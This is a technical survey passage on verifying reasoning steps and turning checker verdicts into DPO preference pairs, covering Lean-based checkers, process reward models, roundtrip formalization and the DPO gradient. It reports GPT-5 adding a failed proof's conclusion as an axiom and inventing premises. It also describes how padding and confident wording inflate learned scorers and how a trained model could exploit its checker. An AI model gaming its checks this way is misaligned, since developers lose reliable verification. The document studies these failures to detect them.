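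DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors came earlier, in the translation. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. In its reasoning trace, it wrote that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", even though Lean had accepted its proof.

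GPT-5's additions are easy to catch because an ordinary program can compare the axioms before and after the second stage. *FaithformBench* similarly doesn't count a result as a proof if the prover changes the statement it was supposed to prove. Such a check couldn't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation because there was nothing to compare, and the model judge missed it.

VeriCoT's search for missing premises encourages a model to invent them, which GPT-5 did even when instructed not to. Only VeriCoT's optional judge can block an invented premise.

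The tests could have missed subtle mistranslations. Kim and colleagues looked mainly at wrong answers, contradictory proofs and altered axioms, and a mistranslation that leads to the right answer, as in the Olympic example, may produce none of these signs. They also sampled some correct answers, but the judge had missed an error in six of the 50 verdicts they checked by hand. The study is therefore good evidence that these two models didn't routinely force proofs, even under pressure, but weaker evidence that subtle mistranslation was rare. Also, neither model was learning from Lean's verdicts during the experiment, and a model trained on a checker could learn to exploit it.

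### Why learned scorers pass wrong steps

Learned step scorers don't depend on translation, but many accept wrong steps that look plausible. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of human-marked solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. A scorer trained on each step separately can therefore do fairly well by tending to mark steps correct.

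The table gives results on PRMBench, a test set of reasoning steps with known errors. PRISM is a scorer that Agrawal and colleagues built by retraining Qwen-PRM-7B.

| Scorer | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |
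| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe the bias towards passing as consistent across existing scorers, but GenPRM is an exception. It rejects about three quarters of flawed steps, and also almost half of the sound ones.

They also argue that false passes do more damage than false fails. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's solutions is sound, and that the checker passes a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and fails a share $b$ of the sound ones. The share of passed solutions that are sound is then:

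$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

If a developer samples many solutions and picks one that passed, this fraction is the probability that the pick is sound. If the checker never passes a flawed solution ($a = 0$), the fraction is 1, and false fails only mean that the developer needs more samples before one passes. If the checker does pass flawed solutions, the fraction is below 1, and more samples don't raise it. The fraction also matters for preference pairs, because the chosen outputs come from solutions that passed.

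The theorem in the paper covers each kind of error separately. When a checker makes both, as real ones do, false fails also lower the fraction, because they remove sound solutions from those that pass. If half of the solutions were sound and the step rates in the table applied to whole solutions, the fraction would be 58% for Qwen-PRM-7B and 65% for PRISM. PRISM's reduction in false passes outweighs its increase in false fails, but that increase makes the improvement smaller.

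PRISM trains its scorer on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect, using a loss that rewards rating the correct step higher. This loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss behind DPO. The human marks in PRM800K gave about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from a solution as incorrect next steps at an earlier point in it.

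A step taken from later in a solution is a useful negative example because it is relevant and hard to dismiss. But it may also be true, and wrong only because it comes too soon. This may be one reason PRISM rejects more sound steps than the original scorer did. Agrawal and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the scorer rated the incorrect step higher, because they considered these too difficult to learn from reliably, although such pairs are the clearest examples of the fault PRISM is meant to fix.

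A small model trained by reinforcement learning with PRISM scored 42.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 31.2% when trained with Qwen-PRM-7B. It scored slightly lower with PRISM on two of the other five benchmarks. PRISM is an improvement, but it still accepts nearly half of the flawed steps on PRMBench.

### Scores that change with presentation

A scorer can also react to features unrelated to correctness. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) rewrote solutions in three ways that should have left their correctness unchanged. They added steps that repeated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered independent steps, and inserted expressions such as "clearly" and "by definition". They tested five learned scorers on 4,687 solutions.

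Repetition had the largest effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the scorer that Agrawal and colleagues set out to improve. Its score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to reordering, which raised its score by more than 10% for 32.8% of solutions. Reordering also lowered the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correct answers by 0.15, from 0.38.

Simple arithmetic can produce the first effect. Many systems score a solution by averaging its step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the overall score changes by:

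$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

A solution with three good steps and one bad one, scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, has an average score of 0.7. Adding four harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.8, although the bad step is still there. Using the lowest step score instead would remove this effect, since an extra step can't raise the minimum.

The 47.6% figure is the share of solutions whose score rose noticeably, not the size of the rise. Because the threshold is relative, an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, even though neither score would earn a pass. Human reviewers also found that rewriting had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered solutions they sampled, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confident wording. Shihab and colleagues removed the damaged solutions they identified, but the reviewers read only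 500 of the rewritten solutions, so other damaged ones may remain.

These results still matter to anyone who ranks solutions by score, because padding alone could decide which of two solutions scores higher. Shihab and colleagues tested three defences, and those that caught more of the manipulated solutions also flagged more of the ones that had not been manipulated.

### Translating there and back

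The obvious fix for symbolic checkers is to test the translation before trusting the proof. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model turns a sentence into a formula, turns the formula back into English without seeing the original, and turns the new English into a second formula. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the first translation that went wrong, repairs it and redoes any later ones.

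Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of rules. After up to three rounds of repair, they matched for 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors and nearly always attributed them to the first translation. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the match rates rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

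A higher match rate doesn't necessarily mean better formulas. Only the first formula matters to someone who wants to check the original sentence, and repairing the second or third translation makes the test more consistent without changing that formula. When Claude directed the repairs, about three quarters of those on the traffic rules and two thirds of those on the wildlife rules were to the second or third translation.

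An annotator who didn't know Z3's verdicts compared 25 of the original rules with their first formulas. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 13 captured the rule's meaning and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 still captured the meaning. This also suggests that a pass is encouraging, but that a failure is often a false alarm caused by a later translation.

Another serious weakness of the method is that it misses errors the translator silently corrects. Suppose a translator turns the false claim 2 × 54 = 118 into the formula 2 × 54 = 108. The English sentence made from that formula will contain 108, and so will the second formula. The two formulas match, so the translation passes even though it changed the original claim. Comparing the new English sentence with the original could reveal the change. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to make this comparison,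 but they didn't use the results to guide repairs. Of the rules that had passed, the model classed about 16% as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model is unreliable on legal language.

### Testing what a translation implies

A second approach tests a translation by its consequences. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, a language model reads the original sentence and writes probes, statements that should or should not follow from it. Lean then tests whether the formal version behaves as expected. One sentence in the study states that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which is a stronger property. A faulty translation left out "closed" and so falsely implied that $1/x$ is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1. A probe about that function exposed the omission.

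To make the probes more sensitive, the system also creates deliberately wrong versions of the sentence, for example by dropping a condition, and prompts for probes that separate them from the original. On a benchmark of more than 2,100 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, this method caught 89.6% of mistranslations while wrongly flagging 3% of good translations. At the same rate of false alarms, a model judge caught 63.3%, and testing only whether the statement could be proved caught 41.2%. Mistakes about types, such as Kimina's change from real to natural numbers, were the hardest to detect, at 66%.

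The probes can also improve translations. When the system generated four candidates, chose the one with the best score, and used failed probes as hints for another attempt, the share of faulty translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

The method has a logical problem when applied to reasoning traces. It treats two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove that each implies the other. But if Lean can prove both statements, it can also prove that each implies the other, even if they are unrelated. The same is true if it can refute both. By that standard, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Pythagoras's theorem. In practice, Lean has only 30 seconds for each question, which is usually too little time to prove a difficult theorem from scratch, so it tends to prove an implication only if the statements are related. But many steps in a reasoning trace are simple calculations that Lean can settle almost at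 once, so the probes would probably be much less informative there.

The system outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. It accepts translations that score at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A developer building training data could instead leave out the translations that score in between, so that the model learns only from verdicts made with some confidence.

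## Turning verdicts into chosen and rejected pairs

A checker judges one trace or one step at a time, but DPO learns from comparisons, so a developer has to decide which outputs to compare. The usual procedure is:

1. Take a prompt, or a prompt followed by the first few steps of a solution, and sample several continuations from the model.
2. Run the checker on each continuation.
3. Set aside any that the checker could not decide, along with duplicates and outputs that are truncated or badly formatted.
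4. Pair a continuation that passed with one that failed. The pass becomes the chosen output and the fail becomes the rejected one.
5. Limit the number of pairs from each prompt, so that a few prompts don't dominate the set.

The model in *Q-Reflector* (2026) judges an action in a graphical interface by comparing screenshots from before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses to each of 880 cases and sorted them by whether the final verdict matched an audited label. They dropped malformed responses, duplicates and cases with a disputed label, and kept at most two rejected responses per case. This left 559 pairs, so at least 321 cases contributed none.

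Losses on this scale are expected, because a prompt yields a pair only if its samples include both a pass and a fail. If each sample passes with probability $r$, the chance of getting both in $n$ samples is $1 - r^n - (1-r)^n$. With five samples, that is 94% for a question the model passes half the time, but only 23% for one it passes 95% or 5% of the time. Prompts of medium difficulty also produce more pairs. With 16 samples, 8 passes and 8 fails can form 64 pairs, while 15 passes and 1 fail can form only 15. The limit in the last step reduces this imbalance, but it doesn't recover the prompts that yielded no pairs.

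### Whole traces, single steps and shared states

To make pairs with VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues take prompts whose first trace passed, sample new traces for them, and keep the new traces that fail. Each pair consists of a whole passing trace and a whole failing one. This method needs no answer key, and every prompt it uses has a chosen output. But it leaves out every prompt whose first trace failed, so the pairs come mostly from questions the model already tends to pass.

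Whole-trace pairs have a known drawback. The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so DPO pushes down every step of a rejected trace, including the sound ones before the first mistake. Lai and colleagues introduced Step-DPO in 2024 to avoid this. As Xu and colleagues describe the method, a person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a solution. The correct steps before it become part of the prompt, and the wrong step is paired with a correct one that could have come next. For step $k$, with $s_{<k}$ for the shared earlier steps, the loss is:

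$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(s_k^w) - \rho(s_k^l)]\big), \qquad \rho(s) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x, s_{<k})}$$

Step-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter outputs. For 36 + 59, the shared prefix might be "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1", the chosen step "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and the rejected step "3 + 5 = 8". An automatic scorer can find the error. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of Step-DPO that uses labels from Math-Shepherd, which estimates whether a step is correct from how often sampled completions reach the right answer.

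*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cut a correct solution at a random step, sampled new endings until one reached a wrong answer, and applied the loss only to the text after the cut. Applying it to the two whole solutions would have given exactly the same result, because the shared steps add the same log-ratio to both sides and cancel in the subtraction. The benefit therefore comes from sharing the opening steps, which separately sampled traces don't do, rather than from leaving those steps out of the loss.

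The cancellation fails if the loss divides each log-probability by the length of the output, as in *MDPO* (Lin, 2025). *MDPO* therefore puts the shared steps in the prompt. It also mixes pairs of three sizes: whole solutions, continuations from the point where the reasoning goes wrong, and single steps in which GPT-4 has corrected a calculation.

Xu and colleagues kept whole traces but weighted each step separately. For each problem, they took the four solutions with the highest average step scores and the four with the lowest, and formed 16 pairs. In a rejected solution, a step with score $r_i$ gets the weight $e^{-\gamma r_i} / \sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}$, where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights differ. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 2, the low-scoring step receives 71% of the penalty and the other two receive 14% each. The method therefore depends on how well the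 scorer locates errors.

When pairs are built from single steps, a checker that tests only validity will pass a step that follows from the earlier ones but contributes nothing to the solution. Whole-trace pairs are less exposed to this problem if the verdict also requires a correct final answer.

Agents act in software as well as write text, so the two outputs in a pair need to start from the same software state as well as the same prefix. If an agent has deleted a file, repeating the earlier conversation won't restore it. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built environments that they could restore to an exact earlier state. They let the model attempt a task, then returned to several points in the attempt and sampled alternative actions at each. The same model completed the task from every alternative, and a program checked whether the outcome met the requirements. When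 one action led to success and another to failure, the two formed a pair, and only those actions entered the loss. The method produced 1,150 pairs.

The verdict in these pairs depends on what happened after the action. Yuan and colleagues ran one continuation from each alternative, so a sensible action followed by a mistake counts as a failure. Running several continuations per action would give a more reliable label but would take more compute.

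Yang, Wan and Wang (2026) combine shared prefixes with a symbolic checker in *ORACLE*. Their model writes each step in a fixed template with separate fields for the facts, the rule and the conclusion. A language model translates the step into symbolic form, and a reasoning engine called Pyke tries to execute it. The search generates nine candidate steps at a time, keeps the best three, and grows three new candidates from each. Once a path reaches the correct answer, they look for steps on it that the engine executed but whose siblings it failed to execute. They pair each such step with a failed sibling, with the executed step as chosen and the sibling as rejected.

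The search ranks candidate steps partly by a language model's rating of whether each step is correct and worth pursuing, but the pair labels depend only on the engine's verdicts. A step that the language model rated as correct and promising can therefore be rejected.

### Errors made to order

A developer can create mistakes instead of waiting for the model to make them. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) took correct steps from existing solutions and replaced every digit with a random one, so that "36 + 59 = 95" might become "71 + 20 = 48". They left out steps without digits. The two versions have the same wording and length, which rules out many irrelevant differences. But the model can learn to recognise a corrupted step by noticing that its numbers don't appear in the question, without doing any arithmetic. The method also never produces a wrong inference in words.

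Lahlou and colleagues also had a weaker language model write the next step and used that step as the rejected one. The weaker model's errors are more natural, but the chosen and rejected steps now come from different sources.

In Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues got the mistakes from the model itself by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. A constant high temperature sometimes produced garbled text, which contains no reasoning error to learn from, so they started at 1.1 and added 0.05 per step, up to 1.4. This reduced the garbling, but text sampled at a high temperature may still differ from the chosen solution in ways unrelated to logic.

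The most useful mistakes are arguably the ones that are hardest to spot. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for near misses: solutions that the model was confident in and that came close to a correct one, but contained a serious flaw. Their checker scores six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and wrong formulas. From about 600,000 traces they kept roughly 10,000 pairs, and gave each a weight based on:

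$$w_{\text{raw}} = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence in the solution, and perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds the text. They rescaled the weights to average 1, shrank each weight's distance from 1 by 70%, and limited the result to between 0.5 and 2. A pair with three times the average raw weight therefore counts 1.6 times as much as an average pair. The lower limit has no effect because the shrinking already keeps every weight at 0.7 or above.

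The formula partly counteracts the selection, because a near miss must be a solution the model is confident in, but confidence lowers its weight. Lu, Zhu and Yu describe their design choices as heuristic. They compared their pairs with random pairs labelled by the final answer, but they changed both the selection and the weights, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered.

### How many pairs point the wrong way

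A pair combines two verdicts, so it has two chances to be wrong. Suppose that 60% of sampled steps are sound, and that the checker passes 20% of unsound steps and fails 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 steps, 50 pass, of which 42 are sound, and 50 fail, of which 18 are sound. So 84% of the passes and 36% of the fails are sound. If a developer draws one pass and one fail independently, the possible pairs are:

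| Chosen step | Rejected step | Share of pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Unsound | 54% | Correct order |
| Unsound | Sound | 6% | Inverted |
| Sound | Sound | 30% | No difference in soundness |
| Unsound | Unsound | 10% | No difference in soundness |

The checker judges 74% of individual steps correctly, but only a little over half of the pairs teach what the developer intended. The main problem is that in 40% of pairs, the two steps are either both sound or both unsound.

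In general, let $p$, $a$ and $b$ be the share of sound steps, the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate, as before. The formula given earlier for passed solutions also gives $u$, the share of passed steps that are sound. The share of failed steps that are sound is:

$$v = \frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

A pair is then in the correct order with probability $u(1-v)$ and in the wrong order with probability $(1-u)v$. The two steps are both sound or both unsound with probability $uv + (1-u)(1-v)$.

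Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

$$\frac{u(1-v)}{(1-u)v} = \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{ab}$$

The share of sound steps, $p$, cancels out, so with the error rates above, correctly ordered pairs outnumber inverted ones by about 9 to 1 whether the questions are easy or hard. Difficulty instead changes how many pairs contain two equally sound steps. If 95% of steps are sound, 88% of the steps that fail are sound too. About 12% of pairs are then in the correct order, 1% are inverted, and 87% have no difference in soundness. Selecting prompts on which the model already does well, as the VeriCoT recipe does, raises the share of pairs with no difference.

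Pairs whose two texts are equally sound can still do harm, because DPO raises the probability of one text and lowers that of the other. If the checker's errors are random, these changes tend to cancel out over many pairs. But if it regularly fails sound steps that share a feature, such as hedged wording, the changes add up and the model learns to avoid that feature. The formula counts such pairs but doesn't show the direction of their effect. It also assumes that errors are independent, although a translator that misreads one attempt at a question may well misread the others in the same way.

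### Whether both outputs must reach the correct answer

Many schemes pair a trace that reached the correct answer with one that didn't. These labels are easy to produce and fairly reliable, but the traces differ in their steps as well as their answers, so the model may learn to prefer the correct answer without learning anything about the steps.

Requiring both traces to be correct removes that difference. *CoME* (2026) samples several traces from a phone-operating agent for each action. When all of them lead to the correct action, it chooses the one with the best reasoning score and rejects one with invalid intermediate steps. When only some are correct, it pairs a correct trace with an incorrect one, and when none are, it uses a reference trace as the chosen output.

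Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also kept only traces with correct answers. A model judge compared the traces in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. Zhang and colleagues discarded ties and inconsistent judgements and took at most four pairs per prompt, which gave 103,000 pairs for training a scorer. The judge considered efficiency as well as validity, so a chosen trace may be better organised than its partner without being more valid.

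This restriction makes sense mainly where unsound traces often reach correct answers, or where false fails are very rare. Step-Controlled DPO examined 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in only 2 of their 369 steps. With 99.5% of steps sound and the error rates from the example above, about 99% of the steps that a checker failed would be sound, so nearly every pair would compare two good steps. On harder problems, where perhaps half of the traces with correct answers contain an invalid step, only about a quarter of the fails would be mistaken at the same error rates.

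VeriCoT's recipe pairs traces without checking their final answers, so both chosen and rejected traces may be right or wrong. The recipe can therefore be used without an answer key, but some pairs will reward a wrong answer because its argument passed the checker.

### Steps that the checker cannot translate

VeriCoT's recipe counts any trace with an untranslatable step as a failure, which builds a preference for translatable language into the data.

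Suppose 60% of steps are sound, the translator can't handle 20% of both sound and unsound steps, and the checker makes no mistakes on the rest. Of 100 steps, 48 are sound and pass, 32 are unsound and fail, and 20 get no real verdict. If those 20 count as fails, they make up 38% of all fails, so in 38% of pairs the chosen step is translatable and the rejected one isn't. The reverse never happens. The model can lower its loss on those pairs most quickly by writing sentences the translator can parse.

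If the rejected response were the earlier tax-law trace and the chosen response left out its remark about possible jurisdictional implications, the pair would teach the model to drop a reasonable qualification.

If the developer sets the 20 undecided steps aside instead, every remaining pair in the example is in the correct order, and both of its steps are translatable. The resulting set is smaller, and it is less varied because subjects that the formal language handles badly will supply few pairs. The developer could also send undecided steps to a model judge, whose errors at least differ from the translator's.

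ORACLE illustrates how often a "fail" can come from translation. Yang and colleagues took 50 steps that the engine had failed to execute from each of six benchmarks and sorted them by cause. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, 76% of the failures were mistakes by the translating model. In the other 24%, the facts or rules were too complex or too badly formatted to translate. On StrategyQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the proportions were 20% and 80%. Neither category consists of invalid inferences, so a rejected step in ORACLE's pairs is one that the engine couldn't run, and it may be good reasoning.

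After another round of training, the share of steps that the engine could execute rose in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 3.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning and more standardised steps. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the training also included fine-tuning on successful paths. Still, one would expect a general rise like this if the model were learning to write in a form the engine can execute.

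The same caution applies to VeriCoT's "ungrounded" verdict, which is weaker evidence against a step than "contradiction". A developer willing to lose some data could reject only traces that contain a contradiction.

### How large a score gap to require

When a checker gives scores instead of a pass or fail, any difference in score could define a pair, but small differences are often noise. For example, Lin's method for finding a faulty step samples continuations before and after the step, and labels the step unreliable if the share of wrong answers rises at all. If a harmless step leaves the true error rate at 50%, the rate measured from eight continuations at each point would still rise by chance 40% of the time.

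One defence is to pair only the best and worst of a larger sample. *LoV3D* (2026), which trains a model to interpret brain scans, scores four candidate reports and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest. When the researchers recalculated the scores with four other sets of weights, 91% to 97% of the pairs stayed the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the exact weights, but an error in one component of the score would remain under all of them.

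Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, set an explicit minimum gap. Their model summarises hospital stays, and a checker labels each claim as supported by the patient's records, contradicted by them, or not addressed. Even the checker's high-confidence contradiction labels were correct only about 29% of the time, though that is far better than the 8% or so expected from picking claims at random.

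Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole summaries. A summary gains one point for each supported claim and loses three for each contradicted claim, with smaller adjustments for unaddressed claims, coverage and repetition. The chosen summary must score at least two points more than the rejected one and contain at most two claims that the checker labels as contradicted. The rejected summary must have at least one high-confidence flag. They obtained 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. The chosen summaries averaged 0.5 apparent contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8.

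Adding up flags helps because several weak signals together give stronger evidence than one. If each flag had a 29% chance of being right, independently of the others, a summary with five flags would contain at least one real contradiction 82% of the time. The flags are probably not independent, so the true figure may be lower. The minimum gap had little effect, since the average gap was about 20 points.

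A large gap makes the label more reliable but the comparison easier. The near misses that Lu, Zhu and Yu looked for have a small gap, so the model has more to learn from them, but the checker is also more likely to put them in the wrong order. Close comparisons are therefore better suited to a checker that seldom makes mistakes, and a noisy checker needs a wide gap.

### Differences other than soundness

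The DPO loss responds to any consistent difference between chosen and rejected texts. If the chosen texts are usually shorter, for example, the model can reduce its loss by writing less. Pairing texts that match on the irrelevant feature, in this case length, prevents this.

| Difference | How it gets into the pairs | Matching that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Each extra step is another chance to fail | Pair outputs with similar numbers of steps or claims |
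| Style | The two outputs have different authors or sampling settings | Sample both from one model with the same settings |
| Format | The verdict also depends on layout | Require both outputs to be complete and correctly formatted |
| Explicitness | The checker passes traces that spell out their premises | Use the same template for both, or add missing premises to both before checking |
| Easy cases | The rejected output is obviously broken | Branch from a shared prefix and pick a rejected output that the model finds about as likely as the chosen one |

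Length can affect which traces are chosen even if every trace is sound. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, independently, and rejects a trace if any step fails. A sound trace of 5 steps passes 77% of the time, but one of 15 steps passes only 46%. The chosen traces will be shorter on average, and the model will learn to write fewer steps.

Some schemes introduce a length difference between the chosen and rejected outputs. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, had a model combine several traces with correct answers into one short version that keeps their shared points. The short version is the chosen output, and the original traces are the rejected ones. Both reach the correct answer, and many of the rejected traces may be sound, but the outputs differ in length and authorship in nearly every pair.

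Liu and colleagues faced the opposite risk, that a summary could avoid errors by saying little. They required the two summaries to differ by at most six claims and rewarded coverage up to a limit. This prevents the worst cases, but length can still have some effect on which summary wins. Six extra supported claims are worth at least six points, three times the minimum gap, so a longer summary can win even if it has as many apparent contradictions as the shorter one.

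Differences in style between chosen and rejected responses often come from a fallback. If even the best candidate scores too low, LoV3D replaces it with the reference answer, and CoME does something similar when no trace is correct. This gives the model a good example on its hardest cases, but the chosen text comes from outside the model, so the model may learn to imitate its style.

Filtering only one side of the pairs has a similar effect. In Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues removed chosen solutions that contained words such as "error" or "apologies", because these suggested a mistake along the way. They labelled solutions as rejected based only on a wrong final answer, so the rejected side could include attempts at self-correction that never appeared on the chosen side. Training on such pairs risks teaching the model not to correct itself. Applying the same filter to both sides would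 avoid this.

Formatting differences can dominate a set of preference pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) counted a solution to a grade-school problem as successful only if it met the full requirements, including putting the answer in a box. Before preference training, about 84% of the unsuccessful solutions lacked the box. If a developer had paired successes with failures then, most pairs would have compared boxed answers with unboxed ones. After training, only about 4% of failures lacked the box, so new pairs would have contained very different mistakes. The contents of a set of pairs depend on when the developer samples it, even if the checker stays the same.

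Matching too strictly on length can also remove useful pairs, since an unsound trace may be short because it skips a necessary step. A tolerance like the one Liu and colleagues allowed is a reasonable compromise. Developers can also test the finished set by trying to guess the chosen output from length or format alone. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the model can learn the same shortcut.

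## What preference training learns from the pairs

A preference pair changes the model through the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Write $m$ for the margin of a pair, $\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts. The gradient of the loss, which Xu and colleagues write out in their paper on Full-Step-DPO, is then:

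$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets moves the model towards the chosen text and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight in the update. It is 0.5 before training, when every margin is zero. It falls to 0.1 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2.2, and rises to 0.9 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly with a margin of −2.2.

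### When the chosen text becomes less likely

The earlier example, with log-ratios of 2 and −3, had a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin and loss, but the chosen trace is then about a seventh as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one about a thousandth as likely. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the reasoning that the checker passed. The lost probability goes to other texts, which the checker may never have examined.

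Preference training can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected texts while making both less likely, because the same parameters determine both probabilities. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a small update changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_w - g_w \cdot g_l$ and the rejected one in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_l - g_l \cdot g_l$. For example, if $g_w \cdot g_w$, $g_w \cdot g_l$ and $g_l \cdot g_l$ are 4, 5 and 9, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4, so the margin grows by 3.

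The overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ tends to be large when the two texts are similar. Pairs of nearly identical texts isolate an error best, so the most informative pairs are also more prone to this side effect.

Short outputs also limit how much training can raise the preferred step's log-probability. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so if the model already writes a step 20% of the time, that step's log-probability can rise by at most 1.6. A margin of 2.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires a difference of 22 between the log-ratios, so nearly all of it has to come from making the rejected step less likely.

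Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, counter the problem by adding a term $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The loss is then $4\lambda$ higher for log-ratios of −2 and −7 than for 2 and −3. They trained on pairs that favour short, correct traces, and report that the combined loss shortened the reasoning while maintaining its quality. When a checker labels the pairs, however, the extra term also raises the probability of every unsound trace that the checker passed by mistake.

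Plain DPO can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied it to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters already trained on worked mathematics solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, one version of Qwen2-7B fell from 88.3% to 27.3%, and Llama-3-8B fell from 78.5% to 62.3%. A third model lost 7 points and the fourth gained 0.9. The losses may have occurred because training made the chosen solutions less probable, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

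### What a shared prefix changes

Steps that both traces share cancel out of the DPO loss, so they also drop out of its gradient. For a pair that differs only in step $k$, the direction of the update is:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})$$

In the 36 + 59 example, the update concerns only "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" against "3 + 5 = 8". Separately sampled traces rarely match this closely. One might begin "6 + 9 = 15" and the other "the units add up to 15". Both openings are sound, but DPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. DPO does not directly push a shared prefix up or down, although changing the later step can still make the prefix more or less likely.

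The update also acts on far fewer tokens. A log-ratio difference of 22 changes each token's probability by about 6% when spread evenly over two traces of 200 tokens each, but roughly doubles or halves it when spread evenly over two steps of 15 tokens each.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Step-DPO, which uses shared prefixes, avoided the collapse but barely raised Qwen2-7B's GSM8K score, from 88.3% to 88.4%. They evaluated a Step-DPO model that other researchers had trained on their own pairs, so the shared prefixes were not the only difference.

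Their own method, Full-Step-DPO, reached 89.3% with whole solutions and no shared prefixes. It weights each step by a learned score, but the differences between these weights can explain little of the 62-point gap with plain DPO, because at the setting they used, the heaviest step in a solution can count at most 1.65 times as much as the lightest. The total weight of each solution may matter more. Full-Step-DPO makes the weights in a solution add up to 1, whereas plain DPO gives every step a weight of 1. A rejected solution of twelve steps therefore no longer outweighs a chosen one of four.

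### The effect of wrong labels

Suppose that a share $e$ of comparisons has the chosen and rejected labels the wrong way round, and that the model cannot tell which ones. If it gives the better text a margin of $m$, its expected loss is:

$$\ell(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1 - e$, which gives:

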